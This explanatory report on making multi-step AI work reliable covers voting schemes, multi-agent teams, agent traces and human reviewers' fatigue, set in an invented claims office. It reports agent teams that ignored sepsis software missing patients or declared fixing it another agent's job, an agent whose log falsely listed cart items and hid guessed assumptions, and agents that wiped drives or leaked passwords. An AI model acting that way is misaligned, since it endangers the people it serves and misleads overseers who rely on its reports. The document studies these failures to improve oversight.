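With p = 0.98 and a required lead of two votes (k = 2), each step in the claims office becomes 99.96% accurate. The chance that all eight steps are right is 99.7%, which leaves about 3 bad claims a day instead of 149. The extra work is modest, because most steps are decided after two votes and the average is 2.08. A lead of three would reduce bad claims to about one every two weeks. The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which is why a lead of three could be enough for a million moves.

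This scheme depends on small steps. If each request covered 100 moves, two answers would match only if all 100 moves were the same, and the computation needed to reach agreement would grow exponentially with the number of moves per request. Meyerson and colleagues also think small steps are safer, because a model that sees only one narrow question has less scope to do harm and its work is easier to audit.

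However, the puzzle suits the method unusually well because every position has one correct next move under the given strategy, so the system can compare votes exactly. It could compare readings of a date the same way, but two fraud scores of 0.31 and 0.35 don't clearly agree or disagree, and two good letters to a customer will almost never match word for word. If voting worked on six of the office's steps but not on fraud scoring or drafting, there would still be about 42 bad claims a day.

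The researchers also supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, so the experiment did not test whether software can produce a complete list of steps. In preliminary work, they had agents propose ways to split up the multiplication of large numbers and vote on the proposals. They report promising results, but multiplication also has an exact answer.

Even a tiny step can be too hard for a model. *LEAD* (2026) tested voting on a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, using OpenAI's o4-mini and 32 votes at each step. The system still failed on larger versions, mainly because the model could not reliably work out the position after a move, even when it chose the right move.

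### Votes that share the same mistake

The formula also requires votes to be independent. If a smudged 3 looks like an 8, the same model will probably read it as an 8 again. Suppose the model repeats half of the 20 daily mistakes at each step on every vote, and the other half are random. Voting removes nearly all the random mistakes, but the repeated ones leave about 78 bad claims a day rather than 3.

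MAKER's errors were not always independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. This happened much more often when the system accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such answers reduced these double errors, although one move still needed 18 rounds of voting. In a smaller test of 10,000 moves, two runs had no errors in common, so the assumption of independence may be close enough to true for simple mechanical steps.

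On less mechanical questions, extra votes from one model may add almost nothing. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the standard formula for what N correlated votes are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applied this measure to rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. Thirty estimates from one model were typically worth about 1.1 independent ones. Thirty from different models would be worth about 1.65. Guessing an unknown quantity is very different from reading a date, so these figures are probably close to the worst case.

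Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote could not identify which one.

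AI tools that judge other software's work can also make the same mistakes as one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine AI judges was worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

Voting among models can't produce a right answer that none of them gives, and the share of such cases varies a lot with the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that no model gave the right answer to 5.2% of the problems in one mathematics test. On a set of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one model got each question right. The paper also proves that correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to determine this share, so an office would have to measure it directly on cases with known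 answers.

Choosing dissimilar models helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten tests. On the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but they also gave 1.2 fewer right answers and left 5.5 more questions without a majority. An office could pass those undecided cases to a person, which is better than accepting a wrong majority answer if somebody has time to review them.

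### Agents that notice a problem and pass it on

Teams of agents can also fail because each agent keeps to its own part of the job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks that included building software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In each team, a project-manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents.

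The agents had instructions to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but nobody could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case meant a death. Catching 95% of cases required treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost to $1,445 even if no one without sepsis was treated. The agents therefore had to compromise between cost and missed cases.

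With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model performs when working alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

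To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' records and back up each judgment with a quotation. Teams ran the finished sepsis software on real data less often than single agents did, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When an agent in a team did discover this, it was also less likely than a single agent to try to fix it. Some agents said that fixing it was another agent's job, some argued that the result was acceptable, and others did nothing. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and first studied it in bystanders at emergencies.

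Differences in testing, discovery and attempted repair statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task. The researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, so even the 84% figure doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety, or telling all of them to report concerns to the project manager, did not reliably close it either. Making one coding agent the safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and permission to change any file, worked better. The table shows how much several changes raised the original team's safety score, in percentage points across the five models. The safety document is a statement of safety requirements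 that the project manager wrote before dividing up the work.

| Change | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The combination was the most reliable remedy, but on the news task it closed only about two thirds of the gap, and the safety lead alone made almost no difference there. The document seems to have worked by making agents more cautious in their own parts, since it did not lead them to test the whole system more often.

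A higher safety score on these tasks also means higher costs or fewer readers. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's compromise as the right one, though a hospital might prefer a different balance. But the teams often chose their balance without running the finished software to see how many patients it missed, which is hard to defend whatever the budget. The study covers only Claude models, and the artificial conflict between goals may have made the gap larger than in ordinary work.

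In the claims office, the equivalent of a safety lead would be a ninth agent that compares finished claims with the original documents and can reopen any of the eight steps. It might find that the power company had already paid. But if it runs on the same model as the first step, it may well misread the same smudged date.

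## Whether seeing the intermediate steps helps people find errors

Suppose a reviewer in the claims office can open any claim and see what the software did at each of the eight steps. If it read 03/05 as 3 May, she might notice that the date could also be 5 March, which she could hardly do from the decision to refuse payment alone. But she also has eight results to read instead of one, and if seven of them look sensible, she may not check the eighth carefully.

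### The case for supervising the process

The machine learning lab Ought (2022) argued that supervising how an AI system reaches its results is better than supervising the results themselves. In an outcome-based system, developers adjust the whole system until its final results score well, and people may not be able to understand its internal parts. In a process-based system, developers split the task into steps that people can understand and supervise those steps directly.

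Ought gave two main reasons for preferring process-based systems. First, some results arrive too late to be useful, such as whether a forecast of a vaccine's effects decades from now was correct. Second, when people can measure the result, a capable system may learn to score well without doing good work.

One of Ought's examples is finding out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The system could search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial with subjects who resembled that person, discard those that fail, and combine the rest. A reader who doesn't know whether iron would help can still check whether a study was randomised. Ought built its research assistant, Elicit, on this principle.

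Ought also expected strong pressure to train whole systems on their final results instead, because this usually improves their scores, even as the separate parts stop making sense. A commenter on Ought's proposal doubted that companies would resist this pressure.

Much of the later work on this idea concerns training. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a model for judging maths solutions was much more reliable when it was trained with feedback on each step, though OpenAI did not know how far this would extend beyond maths. Grading steps for training is a different task from using a finished tool. Users usually see the steps after the software has reached an answer, and they can accept that answer without reading them. Separate experiments are therefore needed to test whether the steps help users.

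### When a reader can check every step on the page

Seeing the intermediate steps helps most when each step contains everything a reader needs to check it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 people step-by-step solutions to school maths problems. Each person judged ten solutions and had to identify the faulty step in any that were wrong.

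In one problem, a bathroom is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long, and the task is to find its area in square feet. A correct solution converts 60 inches to 5 feet and 120 inches to 10 feet, then multiplies them to get 50 square feet. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can check each line.

People who read the steps as plain text found 73.5% of errors. Those who saw an interactive diagram linking each number to the ones it came from found 85.6%, and took about 58 seconds per question instead of 65. This suggests that presentation matters. The study had no group that saw only the final answer, so it doesn't measure the benefit of seeing the steps. The researchers also drew the solutions from a pool of 450 faulty ones and 50 correct ones, so readers who suspected an error were usually right, whereas each step in the claims office is right 98% of the time.

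### Fact-checking in three steps

Checking a fact requires the reader to find and interpret evidence, not just do arithmetic. He et al. tested whether splitting a claim into smaller ones helps people decide if the whole claim is true. For example, their system splits a claim about a trade treaty into three. Each of the 233 participants judged ten claims. They first answered using documents from Wikipedia, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The advice was right for seven of the ten claims.

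The researchers divided people into four groups of 54 to 62:

- One group judged each claim as a whole and then saw only the AI's final advice.
- Another did the same, but the advice came with the three smaller claims and the AI's verdict on each.
- A third group judged the three smaller claims themselves before seeing the AI's verdicts and advice.
- The last group also had to rate how useful each document was.

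The group that saw only the final advice got 71% of the claims right, significantly more than any other group. The AI alone would have got 70%. The table separates the claims the AI got right from those it got wrong.

| What people did | All ten claims | AI right (seven claims) | AI wrong (three claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the final advice only | 71% | 86% | 34% |
| Also saw the AI's steps | 67% | 86% | 24% |
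| Worked through the steps themselves | 66% | 80% | 34% |
| Worked through the steps and rated documents | 62% | 74% | 32% |

Seeing the AI's steps made people easier to mislead. People who started with the right answer and then received wrong advice kept their answer 73% of the time on average when they saw only the advice, but 47% of the time when they also saw the steps. The steps, three short verdicts leading to a conclusion, probably looked like evidence for it even when one of them was wrong.

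Working through the steps removed most of this effect, and people who did this kept their right answers 65% of the time. It helped most with a claim about a moth, for which the AI had wrongly accepted one of the smaller claims. On this claim, 9% of people who saw just the final advice were right, and 26% of those who worked through the steps were. But on a claim about the renaming of the travel company Orient Express, where the AI got two of the three steps wrong, working through them lowered accuracy from 33% to 15%. Averaged over the three misleading claims, people who worked through the steps did no better than people who never saw them.

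People also rejected more good advice (under-reliance), because wrongly judging one part false makes a true claim look false. They judged the smaller claims correctly 73% of the time, so if their mistakes were independent, they would get all three right only 39% of the time (0.73³). If the whole claim is false, a mistake on one of its true parts doesn't change the conclusion.

The results fit this explanation. When the AI correctly judged a claim true, accuracy averaged 86% among people who saw only its final advice and 75% among those who worked through the steps. When it correctly judged a claim false, the averages were 88% and 86%. The largest drop, from 80% to 50%, came on a true claim about the naval service of Adrian Haynes, a Wampanoag chief, because the documents contained too little to settle one of its three parts. Participants had to answer "true" or "false", so their doubt counted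 as a mistake, but an insurer might want a reviewer who notices missing evidence.

People who judged the steps more accurately also got more final answers right. He and colleagues split the people who had worked through the steps into two halves by how well they judged them. The more accurate half got 70% of the final answers right, and the less accurate half got 58%. The researchers conclude that step-by-step work can succeed when people judge the steps well. This is reasonable, but careful people may do better at both, and even the more accurate half only matched the group that saw no steps. Their advantage over the less accurate half came from accepting right advice more often, as they were no better at resisting wrong advice.

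Rating the documents was supposed to make people think harder. Instead, it raised their mental load and lowered their accuracy.

These findings are all based on three misleading claims and on two older models, including GPT-3.5, that the researchers used in January 2024. They also selected claims that the AI had split correctly, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice a missing step.

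### Editing plans and approving actions

An agent's steps are often actions rather than facts, and a user can intervene before they happen. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised a GPT-3.5 agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. Some people could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or change each action as the agent carried out the plan, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

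| Tasks completed correctly | No involvement | Checked actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency task involved two transactions, but the agent's plan put both into one step. Because the agent could take only one action per step, it always missed a transaction unless someone split the step. Most people who could edit the plan still got the wrong result. In the alarm task, the original plan was correct, and people's edits often made it worse.

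For the trip to Japan, the plan was again correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Nobody could see this error in the plan, but people who approved each action had a chance to notice it, and success rose from 6% to 23%. Across all six tasks, none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

A good plan also did not guarantee a good result on the other tasks. The final plan received the top score for quality in 717 cases, and the agent got 235 of them wrong, about a third. In nearly all of these failures, the agent got a detail of an action wrong or failed to produce a valid action. Checking the plan can't catch either problem, so it seems more useful for a person to check the actions.

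The researchers also asked people whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted a judgment as well calibrated if someone trusted a top-quality plan or distrusted a lesser one. About 50% of judgments in every group were well calibrated. Three of the agent's six original plans were top quality, so a person who trusted all six would also have scored 50%. More than 90% of people who could not edit the plans trusted the flawed plan for a television repair.

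The researchers suspect that the plans looked plausible. They had clear headings and numbered steps and covered most of the request. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." The measure may be somewhat strict, though. People who trusted the credit card plan counted as miscalibrated because it had a flaw, but the agent still completed that task 78% of the time when nobody intervened.

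### Aquarium tickets and hidden assumptions

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how people read an agent's trace. Its three studies, with 12 people each, used Magentic-UI, a web agent from Microsoft, where most of the researchers work. Magentic-UI's trace lists the plan, each action and regular summaries, alongside screenshots.

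In the first study, people asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. The family had two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and would visit four times in a year.

A reviewer can check all of the agent's arithmetic and still miss a wrong price. Suppose a day ticket costs $40 for each of the two adults and $30 for the older child, the younger child gets in free, and the family's passes cost $260. Four visits would cost 4 × (40 + 40 + 30) = $440, so the passes save $180. If the agent can't find the child's price and guesses $20, it calculates a saving of $140. If the family lives in Washington State, and residents pay $34 and $24, the saving is $108. In each case the agent correctly multiplies the ticket prices by four and subtracts the cost of the passes.

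In the real study, ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had guessed the child's price. Three people noticed the guess, but none of them found the correct answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington, one because the agent had asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

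The agent also made inconsistent assumptions about where the family lived. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which shows all its prices on one page, it assumed that they lived in Washington. For the aquarium, whose website required visitors to tick a box to claim residency, it assumed that they didn't. It seems to have chosen the easier option both times.

A trace can also be false. When one participant ordered a pizza with side dishes, the agent's log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two. Such mismatches may be common. In the early user study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent agent error was describing one action and carrying out another.

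Omissions are even harder to see because a list of the agent's actions doesn't show what it skipped. On a task to find every tuna appetizer on a recipe website, the agent usually failed because it never scrolled down to the appetizer section.

### Flowcharts, citations and lists of requirements

People in the first study complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions in order. The second explained the answer in a few sentences with links to screenshots. The third listed the requirements for a correct answer, marked whether the agent had met each one, and stated the agent's assumptions. The researchers prepared all three by hand.

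Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, then judged whether finished answers were correct. Each display came with two wrong answers and one right one.

| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

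When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Searching a museum's website for prices is a logical step, but the agent can still read the wrong price. The flowchart described the agent's approach well but showed little about how the agent had carried it out.

Seeing the steps did sometimes expose an error. In one task, the agent had to find Yellowstone hikes recommended by at least three people with children, and one participant noticed that it had never checked whether the reviewers had children. A person who knows how the task should be done can notice a gap like this. The list of requirements makes this easier because it starts with what the answer needs rather than what the agent did.

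The difference between 39% and 65% is only six correct judgments, 9 out of 23 compared with 15. Each display also had its own tasks, so the flowchart may have had harder ones. For some tasks, the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response. The result was a good reason to test the list further, but it does not establish that lists work better.

Some people felt that the list took the evidence out of context. People went back to the full trace eight times when using the list, compared with four times for the flowchart and two for the text with links. On average, people liked the full trace least of the displays, but when the researchers asked eight of them which would best support checking, it came first.

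### Faster checking with more confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues connected the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant the answer was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new people judged answers from an agent running on GPT-5, half with this design and half with an ordinary trace.

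Overall accuracy was 77% with the new design and 73% with the ordinary trace. Readers can also use the published averages to work out how people did on right and wrong answers separately.

| | Ordinary trace | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
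| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People caught no more errors with the new design than with the ordinary trace. Their accuracy rose slightly, but only because they doubted fewer correct answers. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster, although with so few people this difference could be due to chance.

The change in confidence is more troubling. With the ordinary trace, people were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, while with the new design they were about equally sure of both. An office could have used the doubt people felt with the ordinary trace, for example by asking for a second opinion whenever a reviewer felt unsure. This result, too, depends on only 11 missed errors in each condition, and the confidence interval for the increase in confidence only just excludes zero.

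The green ticks may partly explain this, because the researchers based them on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the reader saw a tick. People also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) analysed 96 records of web agents at work and found that only about a quarter of the steps contained anything a person would need to check the answer. The rest were mostly failed attempts and navigation. The system presented in the paper picks out the important pages and opens them as live websites with the agent's filters and searches still in place. If the agent looked for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can see the wrong location and correct it there.

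Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary interface that gave links to sources. Both interfaces included the full trace of the agent's steps. Among correctly completed tasks, HANSEL cut the average time from 168 seconds to 130. When the agent was wrong, people submitted the correct answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it, and the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Average confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without it.

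Saving time is useful, especially when an office can't check everything. But neither experiment shows that these designs help reviewers catch many more errors, though the studies are too small to rule out a modest improvement. An office that judged the designs by how confident its reviewers felt would conclude that they were catching many more.

In both experiments, people knew that their job was to judge the answer, and they could use the web. Many participants in the third Magentic-UI study did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the designs. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life. All 12 worked for a large technology company and had used agents before, so other users might do worse.

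### What a trace should show

Newer agents probably make fewer of the mistakes in these studies, such as failing to scroll down a page. But even a better model can't tell from the aquarium request where the family lives. It can ask the user, and people in the first Magentic-UI study wanted more questions, preferably all at once. But asking about every small choice would defeat the purpose of delegating the work, and Zheng and colleagues found that people checked recommendations less carefully after answering an assistant's questions. Some assumptions will therefore remain for the user to find.

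A trace can make assumptions easier to check by stating them next to the result, such as "This assumes that you live outside Washington" or "I could not find the child's price and used $20". The user can judge the first immediately because she knows where she lives. Several people in the third study also wanted to change an assumption and have the agent redo the work, but the researchers did not test this.

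The claims office could put "Read 03/05 as 3 May" at the top of the reviewer's screen, beside an image of the receipt. It could also list the conditions for paying a claim, with a question mark beside any that the eight steps don't check. One such condition is that nobody else has already compensated the customer. A flowchart of the steps would not include it.

Checking work against a list of requirements helps only if the list is complete. Researchers wrote the lists in the Magentic-UI studies, but a real product would need software to write them, and software that never considered other sources of compensation might also leave them off the list. For a routine job, people who know the work can write the list once for each kind of claim. The software should then have to cite evidence for each item it ticks and put a question mark where it has none.

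## How repeated checking affects the people who check

Participants in those experiments checked a handful of answers, knowing that some might be wrong. A clerk in the invented claims office does similar work every day, and nearly everything she checks is right. That routine can make her worse at the job in three ways: her attention falls as she approves one routine case after another, she overlooks errors because they are rare, and she loses skill at work the software now does.

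### Attention, rarity and skill

Suppose the clerk checks 100 of the software's date readings a day, and 98 of them are right. A careful look takes a minute and almost never changes anything, so a glance soon seems good enough. This is approval fatigue, and conscientious people can develop it too. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

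Rare errors are also harder to spot, even for someone who is rested. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the office improved its software from 98% to 99.9% accuracy, the clerk would meet a mistake once every ten working days instead of twice a day. Even if she then missed 30% of mistakes instead of 7%, fewer would get past her in total, but the office would benefit much less from her checking.

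Skill fades for a different reason: automation takes over the routine work that people used to practise on and leaves them the unusual cases. Bainbridge pointed out that the operators of her day had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience. A new clerk who has only ever approved the software's readings may miss an odd receipt that a colleague with ten years of reading receipts might recognise immediately.

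A break may restore the clerk's attention, but it won't make errors more common or bring back a lost skill.

### Silent errors in 36 programmers' work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people catch errors that trigger no warning. They gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming six short tasks, in two rounds of three. An AI agent wrote the code for each task. In each round, its code was correct once, silently wrong once and visibly wrong once, in an order that varied between people.

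Participants had to run a set of basic checks before handing in the code. Visibly wrong code failed these checks, and a comment explained the problem, while silently wrong code passed. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

In one task, code that added up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

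Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had results. In 34 (79%) of the 43 cases they missed, they were highly confident (4 or 5 on a five-point scale). Their average confidence was only slightly lower when they missed an error than when they fixed one.

Most participants checked the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond the required checks, but often it was not the right thing.

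| How far the checking got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Code contained a silent error | 71 |
| Person tested something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| The test produced evidence of the error | 35 |
| Person recognised the error | 30 |
| Person fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two errors without a relevant test. The largest loss came at the start, when people reran an example or made a vague request to the agent. But in five cases, people had evidence of the error in front of them and didn't recognise it.

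Programming skill was associated with success. Beginners fixed 17% of silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success. This suggests that practice at supervising software may not replace knowledge of the work, which is a reason to take Bainbridge's concern seriously.

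After the first round, participants saw which of their solutions had been wrong. They fixed 28% of silent errors in the first round and 51% in the second. In the second round, their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better, but they didn't check more often. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks.

A visible failure may also have made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, because the 11 cases came from only six people. The difference remained after an adjustment for how hard each task was, but chance probably exaggerated it. If the extra alertness had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 40%, the rate for people who had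 not yet met that round's visible failure, rather than fallen to 9%.

Participants fixed 75% of the errors in the refund task but only 8% in another task, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. Two thirds of the agent's code was wrong at first, far more than people would tolerate in a real tool. Rarer errors might be harder to catch, though one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check important work more carefully.

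### How people answer approval prompts

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding tool approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, so an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

To test whether people refuse a dangerous command when one appears, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would have run, but the testers didn't know this. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

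An automated reviewer, which the company calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic published these results when it made the automated reviewer the default, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers worked in a practice environment where they had little to lose. Those who had already answered 50 requests may also have differed from the rest, perhaps by approving things faster. But even early in a session, more than four in five dangerous commands got through, so fatigue can explain only part of the problem.

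Requests for approval also often leave out what a person needs to know. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports described agents misusing their access to files, or flaws that could let them do so. Some agents had overwritten source code, wiped whole drives or leaked passwords. The way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. Some reports involved both problems.

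An agent may request approval to run "python3 setup.py". The request looks routine, but the script could do almost anything, and reading the request more carefully would not help because it shows only the script's name.

These reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because people seldom file a report when nothing goes wrong. Automatic approval played a part in 28% of the reported accidents, but Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission requests switched off. The two figures cover different tools and periods, so comparing them doesn't show that automatic approval is safe either.

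Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People may not notice or admit such a change, so the true share is probably higher. One interviewee said the agent saved little time if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

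### Neglect or a sensible change of method?

Anthropic's earlier data showed that experienced users of Claude Code use automatic approval more often than newcomers but also interrupt more often. The higher rate of interruptions is hard to interpret, because users who have turned off approval requests can no longer stop an action by refusing it and have to interrupt instead.

There is good evidence that people choose where to direct their attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. The gap suggests that people read plans more closely, although a user may reject a plan that contains no mistake just because they want something different. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. About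 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents during work, and 52% said they checked the result afterwards.

An experienced programmer who ignores 50 harmless requests to read files, and spends the time testing the finished program, seems to be changing methods more than neglecting oversight. That programmer may well catch more errors than one who reads every request.

People using this method can miss silent errors, though, because they interrupt when something looks wrong. The 36 programmers easily handled code that failed visibly but missed most of the silent errors. Anthropic's testers approved commands that should have looked wrong. Automatic approval therefore makes most sense when mistakes show up quickly and people can undo them.

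### Wrong advice in radiology

Medicine offers some of the clearest measurements of how wrong advice affects experts. Sánchez gives detailed figures for a study in which wrong suggestions misled 27 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from AI. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
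|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers invented the suggestions, made them wrong much more often than real products are, and used readings that affected no patient. The study is therefore strong evidence that experts can be misled, but it can't show how often this happens in a clinic.

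Software can also mislead people by failing to mark a problem. In another study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI failed to mark was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

Wrong advice may mislead people as easily when it comes from a person as when it comes from a machine. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, doctors received the same wrong advice labeled as coming from either AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about as much under either label. A second human opinion could therefore also mislead a reviewer who sees it too early.

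### Does using AI make doctors less skilled?

These studies measured mistakes people made while they had AI advice. To find out whether skill fades, researchers have to test people without it.

In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres. The centres had begun to use AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but they still did some examinations without it. The researchers counted how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in these examinations without AI.

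Sánchez reports that this rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced the AI to 22.4% in the three months after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors.

The study has important weaknesses. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, and they compared two short periods in one country. Differences between patients that the statistical adjustment missed, the season, or some other change at the centres may have affected the results. The study also can't separate lost skill from a change in behaviour. Doctors used to marks on the screen may look around less when the marks are gone. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes the role of focus and gaze as uncertain.

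A larger study in Norway found no such fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
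|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but they seem to have neither gained nor lost skill. Their unadjusted rate was higher afterwards than at the start, though the difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for factors such as the older age of the later patients.

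Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss in unaided performance may therefore be temporary and end once doctors stop using AI. It would still be a problem for a hospital that plans to keep using AI and sometimes has to work without it.

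The Norwegian study also doesn't rule out some loss of skill. The experienced doctors didn't find more polyps with the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. The confidence interval for their change includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, similar to the Polish result, though the studies counted different growths. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so their results are very uncertain.

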